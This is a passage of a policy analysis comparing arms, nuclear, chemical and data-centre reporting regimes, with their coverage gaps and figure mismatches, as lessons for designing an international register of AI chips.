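Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), a summary from a British government policy forum, lists concerns about national security, political sensitivity and administrative burden as the barriers to reporting. Restricting access to a report eases the first two concerns but does not reduce the administrative burden.

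No one outside the treaty can use a restricted report or compare it with the other party's figures. About 49 of the 70 reports for 2025 are public, so outsiders can read reports from about 43 percent of the members due to report, although 61 percent reported.

Many of the public reports also lack detail. The ATT Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates weapon types, names trading partners, distinguishes authorizations from deliveries, and gives numbers or values. The Monitor's researchers said at the *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (United Nations, 2026) that only 26 members, or 23 percent, met this standard for 2024, the lowest level they have recorded.

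Restricted treaty reports have kept less information from the public than these figures suggest, because some states publish elsewhere. Stohl and Bramlett found that ten members, including China and Brazil, restricted their treaty reports for 2024 but reported publicly to the UN register for the same year. They wonder whether some of these states want to hide their small arms exports. China's register report, for example, covered only exports of major weapons.

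Nobody knows how many of the states that restrict their reports would stop reporting if they had to publish. If many would, allowing restricted reports brings in information that at least other governments can use. States can also publish only part of a report, as Finland did for 2023 when it published its exports and restricted its imports. Stohl and Bramlett recommend that the secretariat publish combined, anonymous figures from the restricted reports. A compute register could publish combined figures from company reports, although a total from only two or three companies would reveal most of what they wanted to keep private.

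### The exporters outside the treaty

The treaty had 118 members in August 2026. Another 25 states had signed but not joined, so they have no duty to report. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counted 33 members among the 50 largest arms exporters, along with 11 signatories and 5 states that had neither signed nor joined. The 33 members account for only 43 percent of the trade. The 11 signatories account for 48.5 percent, nearly all of it from the United States, which signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not join.

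The next table sorts the 25 largest exporters by treaty status and gives their shares of world exports in 2021–25, from George and colleagues.

| Treaty status | Exporters | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Member | France 9.8%, Germany 5.7%, China 5.6%, Italy 5.1%, United Kingdom 3.4%, South Korea 3.0%, Spain 2.3%, and 12 smaller exporters | 42% |
| Signed but not joined | United States 42%, Israel 4.4%, Türkiye 1.8%, Ukraine 0.3% | 48.5% |
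| Neither | Russia 6.8%, Iran 0.3% | 7.1% |

Even if all 118 treaty members reported every export, their reports would cover less than half of the arms trade. In a year when the United States reports to the voluntary register, its report alone could cover almost as much.

Importers' reports do little to fill the gap. The five largest importers (Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan) received 35 percent of the world's imports, and none is a member of the treaty. In the public reports for 2024, the ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons exported but only 30,000 imported. It attributes the difference to the many large importers outside the treaty.

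### What a binding duty gains and loses

Stohl and Bramlett list the countries that had reported on 2024 to each scheme by October 5, 2025. The treaty had 72 reports and the register 68, and neither had one from the United States, Russia or France. For each scheme, the table adds up the export shares, as five-year averages, of whichever of the 25 largest exporters had reported. It makes the generous assumption that their reports were complete.

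| Scheme | Share of world exports handled by reporting states | Share handled by states with public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | 32% | 26% |
| UN register | 39% | 39% |

The voluntary register did better on both measures. Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine reported to it without having joined the treaty, and China and Brazil used it to publish information that they restricted under the treaty. But the register's lead depends partly on reused treaty reports. A UN expert group found that this reuse had increased reporting from regions that previously sent few reports, especially Africa and Latin America.

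States report at a higher rate under the treaty than to the register, but comparing the overall rates exaggerates the treaty's advantage. In October 2025 the treaty's reporting rate for 2024 was 64 percent, while 35 percent of UN members had reported to the register. States that join an arms control treaty are more likely to have working export controls and governments that accept some openness, so they might report more often even without a legal duty. The register can be used to test this, because reporting to it is voluntary for every state. About 55 percent of the treaty members due to report under the treaty had reported to the register for 2024, compared with about 8 percent of the UN members outside the treaty.

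Among the treaty's members, the reporting rate was only about 9 percentage points higher under the binding scheme than under the voluntary one. This gap looks too small because members can reuse their treaty reports for the register. For 2020, before the treaty's form offered that option, about 57 states, or 54 percent of the members required to report, had reported under the treaty by the next conference. The register had 39 reports by the end of 2021. Even if all 39 had come from treaty members, their rate would have been only 37 percent, so the gap was at least 17 points.

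The legal duty does not explain all of that either. The treaty also has a secretariat that works on reporting, yearly conferences where members urge each other to report, and training partly funded by the European Union. A voluntary register could have all of these. A reasonable guess is that an obligation without penalties raises participation by 10 to 20 percentage points among states willing to accept it, and that some of this gain comes from the accompanying support.

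The duty may also drive states away, but this is harder to establish. The United States refused to join the treaty, but it has since withdrawn from the voluntary register too, so the legal duty was probably not its only objection. Russia, Israel and Türkiye are better evidence, because all three stayed out of the treaty but have reported to the register. Israel and Türkiye did so for 2024, and Russia did so in almost every year until its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Together the three account for 13 percent of world arms exports. China is a counterexample, since it joined the treaty in 2020 and reports under both schemes.

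For exporters' reports, a binding duty may lead members to report more of the volume they handle, but those members may handle less of the total. As an invented example, suppose that a voluntary scheme open to everyone captures 60 percent of the volume, and that a duty would raise reporting among those who accept it to 80 percent. The binding scheme would then cover more only if its members handled over 75 percent of the volume, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The Arms Trade Treaty's members handle 43 percent. A compute treaty could cover more than a voluntary scheme only if the few states that dominate the supply of AI chips joined it, and one large state's refusal could remove more coverage than the duty added among everyone else.

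## Voluntary reports on plutonium and nuclear exports

A few large exporters affect the Arms Trade Treaty's coverage more than its other hundred members do, so a register might do better to concentrate on the states that most affect its coverage. In nuclear reporting, nine states agreed in the late 1990s to publish their civil plutonium stocks every year, while an older voluntary scheme invited all states to report nuclear exports. Under both schemes, states send their reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear material.

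### Nine states and their plutonium

Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel. Reprocessing plants separate it from the used fuel, and it can then go into new fuel or weapons. In late 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines for managing plutonium. The guidelines, known by their document number INFCIRC/549, are statements of national policy rather than a treaty. They appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998).

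Each government promises to publish the size of its civil stock of separated plutonium as of December 31. A one-page form divides the stock between reprocessing plants, fuel factories, finished fuel and other places. Governments round the figures to 100 kilograms and may report any amount below 50 kilograms as "under 50 kilograms".

The guidelines do not cover plutonium in military use. They apply to former military plutonium once a government has declared it surplus, although China and Russia promised to report theirs only after moving it to civil use. Estimates of plutonium still inside used fuel are rougher and go on a separate form, which China never agreed to fill in.

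The table gives the stocks at the end of 2024, taken from *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.

| State | Declared civil plutonium, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 tonnes, including 24.1 foreign-owned |
| France | 113.7 tonnes, including 14.45 foreign-owned |
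| Russia | 66.1 tonnes |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes |
| Japan | 8.6 tonnes, plus 35.8 abroad |
| Belgium | Less than 50 kg in some categories |
| Switzerland | Less than 2 kg |
| Germany | None |
| China | No report |

Eight of the nine states reported, declaring about 379 tonnes of plutonium in total. Only 146 tonnes are under international safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the IAEA or its European counterpart. For the rest, outsiders have to trust the government that reports it.

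The form allows a limited check because states report both the foreign plutonium they hold and their own plutonium held abroad. Japan reports 35.8 tonnes abroad, all of it in Britain and France, and those two countries declare 38.6 tonnes of foreign plutonium, enough to include Japan's. The British figure also includes 1.58 tonnes that belong to Italy, which does not take part. A compute register could likewise include some chips owned by non-participants if data center operators reported all the chips in their buildings, whoever owned them.

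The founders hoped that other states with civil plutonium would adopt the guidelines, but none appears to have done so. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), are also outside this scheme.

### China's missing reports

China's last declaration, sent on September 18, 2017, is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). China reported a stock of 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. As of March 2, 2026, its reports for 2017 to 2024 were missing.

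China's first missing report would have looked like another late one. The IAEA's list of declarations shows that China had been late before, sending its figures for 2008 and 2009 together in December 2010. China has not announced a withdrawal, and it appears to have given no public reason for not reporting. By contrast, when it suspended its reports to the UN arms register in the 1990s, it stated a grievance that another government could resolve.

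The loss was trivial by tonnage. According to the panel's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018), Britain held 136.1 tonnes at the end of 2017, and Russia's stock had grown in a year by 1.8 tonnes, 44 times China's entire declared stock of 40.9 kilograms. China's stock was too small for the form's normal rounding, and China could have reported it as "less than 50 kg".

The reports had never revealed much about China's total plutonium either. In its *Countries* profile of China, the panel estimates the military stock at 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes. On that estimate, China's last report covered about 1.4 percent of its separated plutonium.

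In 1987 China announced that it would end military reprocessing at Plant 404, in Gansu Province, and build a civil plant, according to a history by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank. China declared no civil plutonium for 1996 and reported its first 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010. It began to expand its plutonium production capacity shortly before the reports stopped, according to a later analysis by the foundation. It was also building fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use.

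Analysts disagree about the purpose. The Japan Times (2023) reported that American intelligence officials expected one of these reactors, the CFR-600, to produce weapons-grade plutonium and said it could help China increase its warheads as much as fourfold in 12 years. In the same article, Pavel Podvig, an analyst at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said it was entirely possible that the program was purely civilian, but that the end of the reports made him nervous. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation estimates that civil plants could supply material for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, if China disregarded the political risks. This estimate of capacity does not show that China intends to use the plants that way. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires.

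The missing reports would have narrowed the range of plausible stocks. China's declared stock grew by about 4.5 kilograms a year between 2010 and 2016, and at that rate it would have reached 77 kilograms by the end of 2024. If China had instead added a tonne a year, to take a hypothetical rate, it would have about 8 tonnes. That would be 2 percent of the world's declared civil plutonium, but nearly three times China's estimated military stock. Both totals are consistent with the public declarations, although they differ by a factor of about 100.

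Complete reports would have shown roughly when China's plutonium stock began to rise quickly, which is the kind of warning people want from a compute register. They would still not have revealed China's plans for the plutonium.

Other members have missed reports with far less effect. The panel's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) found that neither the United States nor Britain, which together hold half of the declared total, had sent its 2023 figures to the IAEA by March 7, 2025. But Britain had already published its figures at home, and the panel could reuse the American figures for 2022 because it expected little change. How much a missing report matters therefore depends less on the size of the stock than on how fast it is changing.

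### A scheme open to every state

The IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme of 1993 was originally meant to be much broader. In 1974, three nuclear powers had volunteered to report to the agency any nuclear material they exported to states without nuclear weapons, and France and China later did the same. This let the agency match the shipper's report with the receiver's. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq's secret weapons program had relied on imported equipment, which these reports did not cover.

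*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces how the agency's proposal shrank over the following year.

| Proposal | Nuclear material | Equipment and non-nuclear material | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | Exports, imports, production and some stocks | Exports, imports, production and stocks | Routine verification |
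| May 1992 | Exports, imports and stocks | Exports and imports | Only to resolve inconsistencies |
| January 1993 | Exports and imports | Exports | Questions to states, with no new right of access |

The listed equipment is specially designed for nuclear use, such as parts for enrichment plants. The non-nuclear materials include heavy water and reactor-grade graphite. The list never included "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, even though Iraq had bought those too.

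Several governments doubted that verification was worth its cost. Japan objected that reporting on equipment would require it to change its laws significantly, and India said it would be hard to collect the information from commercial manufacturers. Mexico did not want the agency to adopt an equipment list written by a small group of exporters. The agency's board kept the exporters' list "for reasons of convenience only" and required its own approval for any update. China, Mexico and Algeria also objected to calling a voluntary arrangement "universal".

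The compromise drew commitments to take part from 35 states and the European Union, but few had submitted reports, by the agency's account for 2022 (cited in Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). The agency applies safeguards in about 190 states, so fewer than one in five had made the commitment. No count of yearly reports appears to be public, nor does any estimate of the share of nuclear trade they cover.

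A binding duty has largely replaced the scheme, so the low numbers are not a fair test of voluntary reporting in recent years. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards. A state that brings it into force must report each quarter on every export of listed equipment and non-nuclear material, giving the quantity, the date and the intended location of use. It has to confirm imports only if the agency asks.

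This duty has gaps too. At the end of 2024, 31 states with full safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT have protocols, but China and Russia accepted only measures on their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

### How inspectors use export reports

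IAEA analysts compare exporters' reports with importers' confirmations and with trade data from public sources. If trade data point to an unreported nuclear export, the agency can write to the government for an explanation and, if necessary, ask to visit a site. Goodman and Stern say such comparisons have helped detect anomalies. Export dates have occasionally shown when a nuclear activity started or stopped, and some of these timelines contradicted what the agency had been told.

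An export report is especially useful when the buyer's country has no Additional Protocol, because the agency may have little other information about that country. If Nvidia or a server maker reported sales to a country that refused to join a compute register, those reports would be useful for the same reason. But the nuclear reports give the location of intended use, and the agency can compare them with other information. A voluntary register with only yearly totals by country would give its staff much less to investigate.

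The equipment list is also out of date. The protocol still uses a version from April 1994, although the exporters' group has amended its own list 13 times since then. The board can update the protocol's list without renegotiating the protocol, but no state has formally proposed a change. An AI chip list last updated in 2021 would omit the H100. A fixed performance threshold would instead cover more ordinary chips every year.

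### The case for and against a small group

The plutonium scheme has kept far more of its original design than the export scheme. Its nine founders agreed on a common form, and most of them still complete it almost three decades later. The export scheme, an open invitation from the IAEA, lost most of its planned content before it began, because states with little nuclear trade had a say in the rules and large suppliers disliked the cost. A compute register would gain more from nine useful reports than from a hundred nil returns. A small group is also easier to monitor, because a missing report is easy to notice.

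The obvious weakness is that when a member stops reporting, no one else can supply the missing figures. China's plutonium comes from its own plants and crosses no border, so no other government has a record of it. By contrast, if a large chip importer stopped reporting, its suppliers could still report what they sold to it. The other eight members also had no way to penalize China for stopping. They could ask it to resume, and they have kept reporting themselves.

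The scheme did not collapse when China stopped reporting, which is somewhat reassuring. Japan has published its figures every year since, even though it is China's neighbor and China claims that Japan's plutonium stock is a potential threat. But the remaining members may have had other reasons to publish, such as reassuring their own voters, and a chip supplier might be quicker to stop reporting if a rival did.

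A small group also has a legitimacy problem. Other countries would probably repeat Mexico's 1992 complaint if American and allied companies wrote the rules for a compute register and then asked everyone else to adopt them. Belfield's proposal to start with six companies avoids the risk of China withdrawing only because it leaves China out.

### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks down

Nuclear material is much easier to count nationally than AI chips. The guidelines allow governments to store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at reprocessing plants, fuel factories and other authorized sites, and they require regular physical inventories. A government therefore knows its total before it fills in the form. AI chips are spread over many more buildings, their owners can resell them, and few if any governments keep a national account of them. These difficulties matter less for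 reports of first sales, because chip designers already record those sales.

Governments have overcome the obstacle of private ownership in the nuclear trade by requiring companies to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements* makes licensed companies report their nuclear equipment exports every quarter. A compute register could likewise be voluntary for states, with each participating state requiring its companies to supply the data. Without such laws, the register would need every company's consent, and some would withhold it to protect their customers' secrets.

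The largest difference is the pace of growth. The declared plutonium stock rose by about 5 tonnes in 2024, or 1.3 percent. If a stock grows by a fraction *g* each year, the share of today's stock that a report *t* years old fails to show is

1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*t*.

At 1.3 percent annual growth, an eight-year-old plutonium report would miss about 10 percent of the present stock. If a country's compute doubled every year (an illustrative rate), a one-year-old report would miss half of it, and an eight-year-old report would miss 99.6 percent. Experts could fill in a missing American plutonium figure by repeating the previous year's, but they could not do that for long for a large holder of AI chips. A small compute register would need reports at least every quarter, and its staff would need to treat a few months without a report from a major member as a serious gap.

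## Exchanges on dual-use goods: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Chemical Weapons Convention

AI chips have both civilian and military uses, like the dual-use goods that the nuclear export reports leave out. Trade in them is harder to report than trade in tanks, because most buyers are ordinary companies and governments first have to agree on which chip models matter. Two existing schemes deal with trade in dual-use goods. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states confidentially tell each other about some of their export licenses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nearly every state must declare its trade in certain chemicals, and an international secretariat compares exporters' figures with importers'.

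### What Wassenaar members tell each other

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to replace a Cold War system of export controls aimed at the Eastern bloc. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, control exports of these items under their own laws, and exchange information voluntarily. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government alone decides whether to approve an export.

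The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contain the rules of the exchange as of July 2014. Some dual-use goods are also on a "sensitive" or "very sensitive" list, and members share more about these.

| Dual-use items | Refused licenses | Approved licenses or actual transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic list | Totals, twice a year | No notice |
| Sensitive and very sensitive lists | Each refusal, within 60 days | Totals, twice a year |

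Notices about individual refusals should name the intended recipient, any middlemen, the end user, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. If another member approves an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item within three years, it has to tell the other members within 60 days. This makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to try another unnoticed.

Notices about approvals contain much less. They give the exporting country, the destination country, the item's number on the list, a short description and the number of units, but not the buyer's name.

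Members treat all of this as privileged diplomatic communication, so outsiders can't calculate how many members send the notices or how much of the trade the notices cover.

### Why the notices are not a record of transfers

A refused export license usually means the sale did not happen, so a list of refusals shows which buyers worried governments but not where the goods are. A smuggler who gives a false destination may well receive a license, and one who never applies will not be on the list.

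The totals of approvals come closer to a record of transfers, but they leave out everything on the basic list. For sensitive items, members may count licenses instead of transfers, a choice that also makes Arms Trade Treaty reports hard to compare. Members only have to include exports relevant to the arrangement's purposes, which leaves room for judgment. The notices cover only exports to non-members, so an American sale to Japan or Russia, which are both members, needs no notice.

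If AI chips were on the sensitive list and a member approved the export of 20,000 of them to Malaysia within six months, the other members would learn the destination, the list item and the number, but not necessarily the model. The notice would not identify the buyers or show where the chips went afterward. If AI chips were only on the basic list, there would be no notice.

The refusal notices may be more useful to copy. Chip designers and server makers could confidentially share the names of buyers they had turned down, but they would need to check that competition law allowed it. Such an exchange would not increase a compute register's coverage, but it might prevent more diversion than a public table of totals.

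### The states outside

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states are not members.

Taiwan is the most serious absence for AI chips, because its factories make most of them and it sends no export notices. China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia are also non-members. China both makes and buys AI chips, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building large data centers, and smugglers have sent chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. A member's sale to a Malaysian company could at least appear in a six-monthly total, but no one would have to report a shipment from Malaysia to China, because neither country is a member. A non-member can copy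 the Wassenaar lists into its own law, but that doesn't make it part of the exchange.

Joining the Wassenaar Arrangement requires the consent of every member. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* describes Russia as blocking Montenegro, and quotes a European Commission report that an unnamed member had blocked Albania. A compute register with the same rule might be unable to admit a major chip importer that wanted to report.

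### Russia's veto and the missing AI chips

Changes to the lists also require consensus. SIPRI found that Russia had vetoed several additions after invading Ukraine, and that a growing number of states and the EU had responded by adopting their own controls. By late 2024 the United States and its allies were examining a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

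The arrangement still functions. Members updated the lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), and published the new versions that December. Russia's veto seems to affect particular technologies, probably including advanced AI chips.

The EU's control list normally follows the international ones. In 2025, however, the EU added several technologies that Russia had blocked, including advanced computing chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which draws on a European Parliament briefing. It put its chip controls in a separate series of EU-only entries. On November 19, 2026, the EU extended them to more chips for data centers, again without a consensus decision, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list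 update* (2026).

The AI chips that the United States controls almost certainly don't have their own category on the common list, because the EU would hardly need separate entries for them if the list already covered them. Older entries for powerful computers may still cover some of the servers that contain these chips.

The EU's thresholds can cover one chip and exclude another with the same peak computing power, which is measured as Total Processing Performance (TPP). The 2025 entry covers any chip with a TPP of at least 6,000. The new entry adds data center chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. A data center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 7.5, so the EU controls it. A chip with the same TPP but an area of 600 square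 millimeters has a density of 5.0, so the new entry does not apply.

A compute register with this definition would count the first chip and omit the second. Designers might then make slightly larger chips to stay off the register, as they might to avoid export controls. The register's operator would need to revise the threshold often, and under a consensus rule one unwilling member could block each revision. But if each state used its own threshold, exporters and importers would disagree about what to report. Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention give some idea of how often such disagreements occur.

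### Yearly declarations of chemical trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it. Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have peaceful uses, so the treaty sorts them into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

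Each year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their total imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), along with the amounts for each partner country. These declarations are mandatory, but minimum quantities apply, from 1 kilogram a year for the most strictly treated part of Schedule 2 to 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3.

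Even a binding duty to declare does not ensure that every member reports. In its annual report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 102 members that had declared their activities for 2023, 76 of them on time. Yet the declarations showed 124 members trading in Schedule 3 chemicals, so at least 22 must have appeared only in mirror reports, where a trading partner named them. Some of these probably traded too little to owe a declaration, but others may have failed to report.

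The declared trade came to about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. These figures can be used to test accuracy, but not to calculate a coverage rate without an independent estimate of the total trade.

### How often the two sides disagree

The OPCW records a "transfer discrepancy" if one country declares trade above the minimum and the other declares none, or if both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the minimum. The table's 2019 figures are from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The 2022 and 2023 figures are from the OPCW's 2024 and 2025 reports, respectively.

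| Year of trade | Transfers declared (Schedules 2 and 3) | Above the minimum | With a discrepancy | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

A "transfer" is presumably a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, because members declare yearly totals. The rate is based on the number of transfers, not their tonnage, so a few large transfers that match could account for more tonnage than hundreds of small ones that don't. It also excludes the half of all transfers that are below the minimum.

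These governments have a legal duty to report and years of practice, and a secretariat writes to them about their errors. Even so, most of the figures it can compare do not match. The Stimson Center found similar rates of mismatch before 2019. A voluntary compute register would have less authority to demand corrections, so it is likely to have many mismatches in its first years.

The two sides agree far more often on Schedule 1 chemicals. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both countries had notified and declared 28. For 2022 it was nine out of ten. This test is easier because it checks only whether both sides reported a transfer, not whether their quantities matched. But governments also notify these transfers individually, not just as part of a yearly total, and few countries handle the chemicals. Large shipments of AI chips could also be reported individually, which would make missing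 reports much easier to trace.

Inspectors also find problems in the declarations of industrial sites. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and in 108 of them recommended adding information to the declaration. Most of these gaps were not signs of cheating, but deliberate concealment does occur. Syria has amended its original chemical weapons declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and four research facilities. At the end of 2024, 19 issues with that declaration were still unresolved.

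### Why the figures differ

Most known causes of mismatches are mundane. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists them for officials who have to explain a mismatch. Drafting errors are among the most frequent. An official may enter kilograms as tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half because their country uses the comma as a decimal mark.

The next table pairs other causes with problems that a compute register would probably have. The right-hand column is inference.

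| Cause | In chemical declarations | In a compute register |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The two countries set different minimum concentrations or weights | The two countries set different performance thresholds |
| Mixtures | One side reports the weight of the whole mixture, the other only the listed chemical | One side reports servers, the other the chips inside |
| Dates | The goods leave in December and arrive in January | The same, at the end of every reporting period |
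| Transit | The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The exporter names the reseller's country |
| Free ports | A government does not know about goods in its own free trade zone | Chips wait in a zone for a later buyer |

Customs codes are a further difficulty. The OPCW publishes a handbook that gives the codes for scheduled chemicals, and the 2024 edition includes 2,236 of them, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). AI chips have no international customs code of their own. Customs officers classify them with ordinary processors if they arrive loose and with computers if they arrive in servers, so a government could not find them by searching its trade records for one code.

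Two countries can follow the rules and still declare different amounts for the same trade because their thresholds differ. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures that contain more than 10 percent of a chemical, and the importing country counts only those with more than 30 percent. The exporter therefore declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21. Such differences are fairly common. Britain applies no minimum quantity when it collects data on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

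A reporting threshold applied to each company misses more trade than one applied to the country's total. In another of the OPCW's examples, both countries collect reports only from companies that trade at least a tonne. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6, because each total omits companies below the threshold. The treaty requires countries to add up all their companies' trade before applying the threshold. If a compute register instead exempted each company with fewer than 500 chips, ten companies could import 400 each, leaving 4,000 chips unreported.

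More frequent reporting makes the problem with dates worse. If goods take two weeks to arrive and leave at a steady rate, about 4 percent of a year's shipments are still in transit at the end of December, compared with about 15 percent of a quarter's shipments at the end of each quarter. Because compute is growing fast, the register still needs quarterly reports, but it would have to carry shipments in transit over to the next quarter before comparing the two sides.

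When the OPCW asks about a discrepancy between two governments' figures, each government can correct its figures, explain the difference, or reply that it has checked and found no error. If both give the last answer, the discrepancy remains unexplained.

### One shipment counted as chips and as servers

Mixtures in the chemical trade are a close parallel to servers. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture of two listed chemicals. The importer declares the ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, which also add up to 58. The two countries agree about what crossed the border, but the comparison produces three discrepancies because none of the three entries has a counterpart.

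The same thing could happen with AI chips. Suppose a company exports 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each, and the exporting country reports 8,000 chips while the importing country reports 1,000 servers. If the register has separate lines for chips and servers, it now has two discrepancies, because the 8,000 chips have no matching import and the 1,000 servers have no matching export. If the register's staff convert the servers to chips, the two entries match at 8,000. But if they then add the entries instead of comparing them, they get 16,000 chips, twice the real number.

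Now suppose that smugglers divert 50 of the servers on the way, so the importing country reports 950. At eight chips per server, that is 7,600 chips, so 400 are missing. Without the conversion, the register's staff see 8,000 from the exporter and 950 from the importer, which looks like the harmless mismatch in the first case. After seeing a few hundred harmless mismatches, they would probably blame the units again. Conversion also depends on knowing the server model. If the 950 servers could hold either four or eight chips each, the importer received between 3,800 and 7,600 chips, and the staff could not tell how many were missing.

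A compute register could avoid most of this by always counting AI chips by model, whether they are shipped loose, on circuit boards or inside servers. Exporters in the EU already need to know which chips are in their machines, because EU controls also cover computers and electronic assemblies that contain the listed chips.

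## Existing reporting by data centers and AI companies

Some schemes already collect information from data centers and AI companies, although none was designed to count AI chips. The European Union requires larger data centers to report their energy use. AI companies can publish voluntary reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The United States proposed mandatory reports on very large computing clusters in 2024, and Malaysia plans to make data centers declare some of the chips they import.

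### A binding duty in the European Union

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every data center in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment to report its energy and water use annually, along with the site's owner, location, installed power and server capacity. Each report covers the previous calendar year. The first was due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due each May 15.

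On the rough assumption that an AI chip and its share of the server need 1.25 kW, a 500 kW site has room for about 400 chips, so the threshold is low enough to include any site that matters for training large models. But data centers on the same campus report separately, so two neighbors with 450 kW each would both be exempt.

In the first round, 770 data centers reported. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared, put this at 35 percent of an estimated 2,199 sites. The table shows the eight countries with the most data centers.

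| Member state | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Other 19 states | 631 | 91 | 14% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no reporting sites. Estonia sent data on three sites, but only as ranges that the consultants could not use.

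The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 sites includes an unknown number that are too small to be required to report. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above the 500 kW threshold. If all 2,199 sites were above it, 28 percent of the sites required to report would have done so. If only half were, the figure would be 55 percent. The estimate may also miss some sites, because it relies partly on a directory that operators join voluntarily.

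Coverage is even harder to work out because the consultants counted buildings. A missing AI campus therefore lowers the reporting rate by the same amount as a missing server room. Only 55 of the reporting sites had more than 10 megawatts (MW) of installed power, and a few missing sites of that size could matter more than hundreds of small ones.

### Why a legal duty produced so few reports

Governments were responsible for much of the failure. *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025) found that most member states had not completed their first reports by the end of January 2025, more than four months after the deadline. Twenty-one had not enacted the national rules required for reporting. Three had not named a representative to start the process, so their operators could not report. Germany, which had its own law with a lower threshold of 300 kW, did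 far better, though it also submitted its data late.

The other large problem was colocation data centers, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. They made up 54 percent of the reporting sites. Their operators often don't know what the servers are doing, and contracts may forbid them to share what they do know. The EU nevertheless requires them to collect computing data from their customers. Uptime Institute (2025), a company that certifies and advises data centers, called this "unworkable".

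A compute register that relied on data center operators would have the same difficulty. Collecting the information from the chips' owners would work better, even though that means finding several owners in one building.

### Server capacity and data quality

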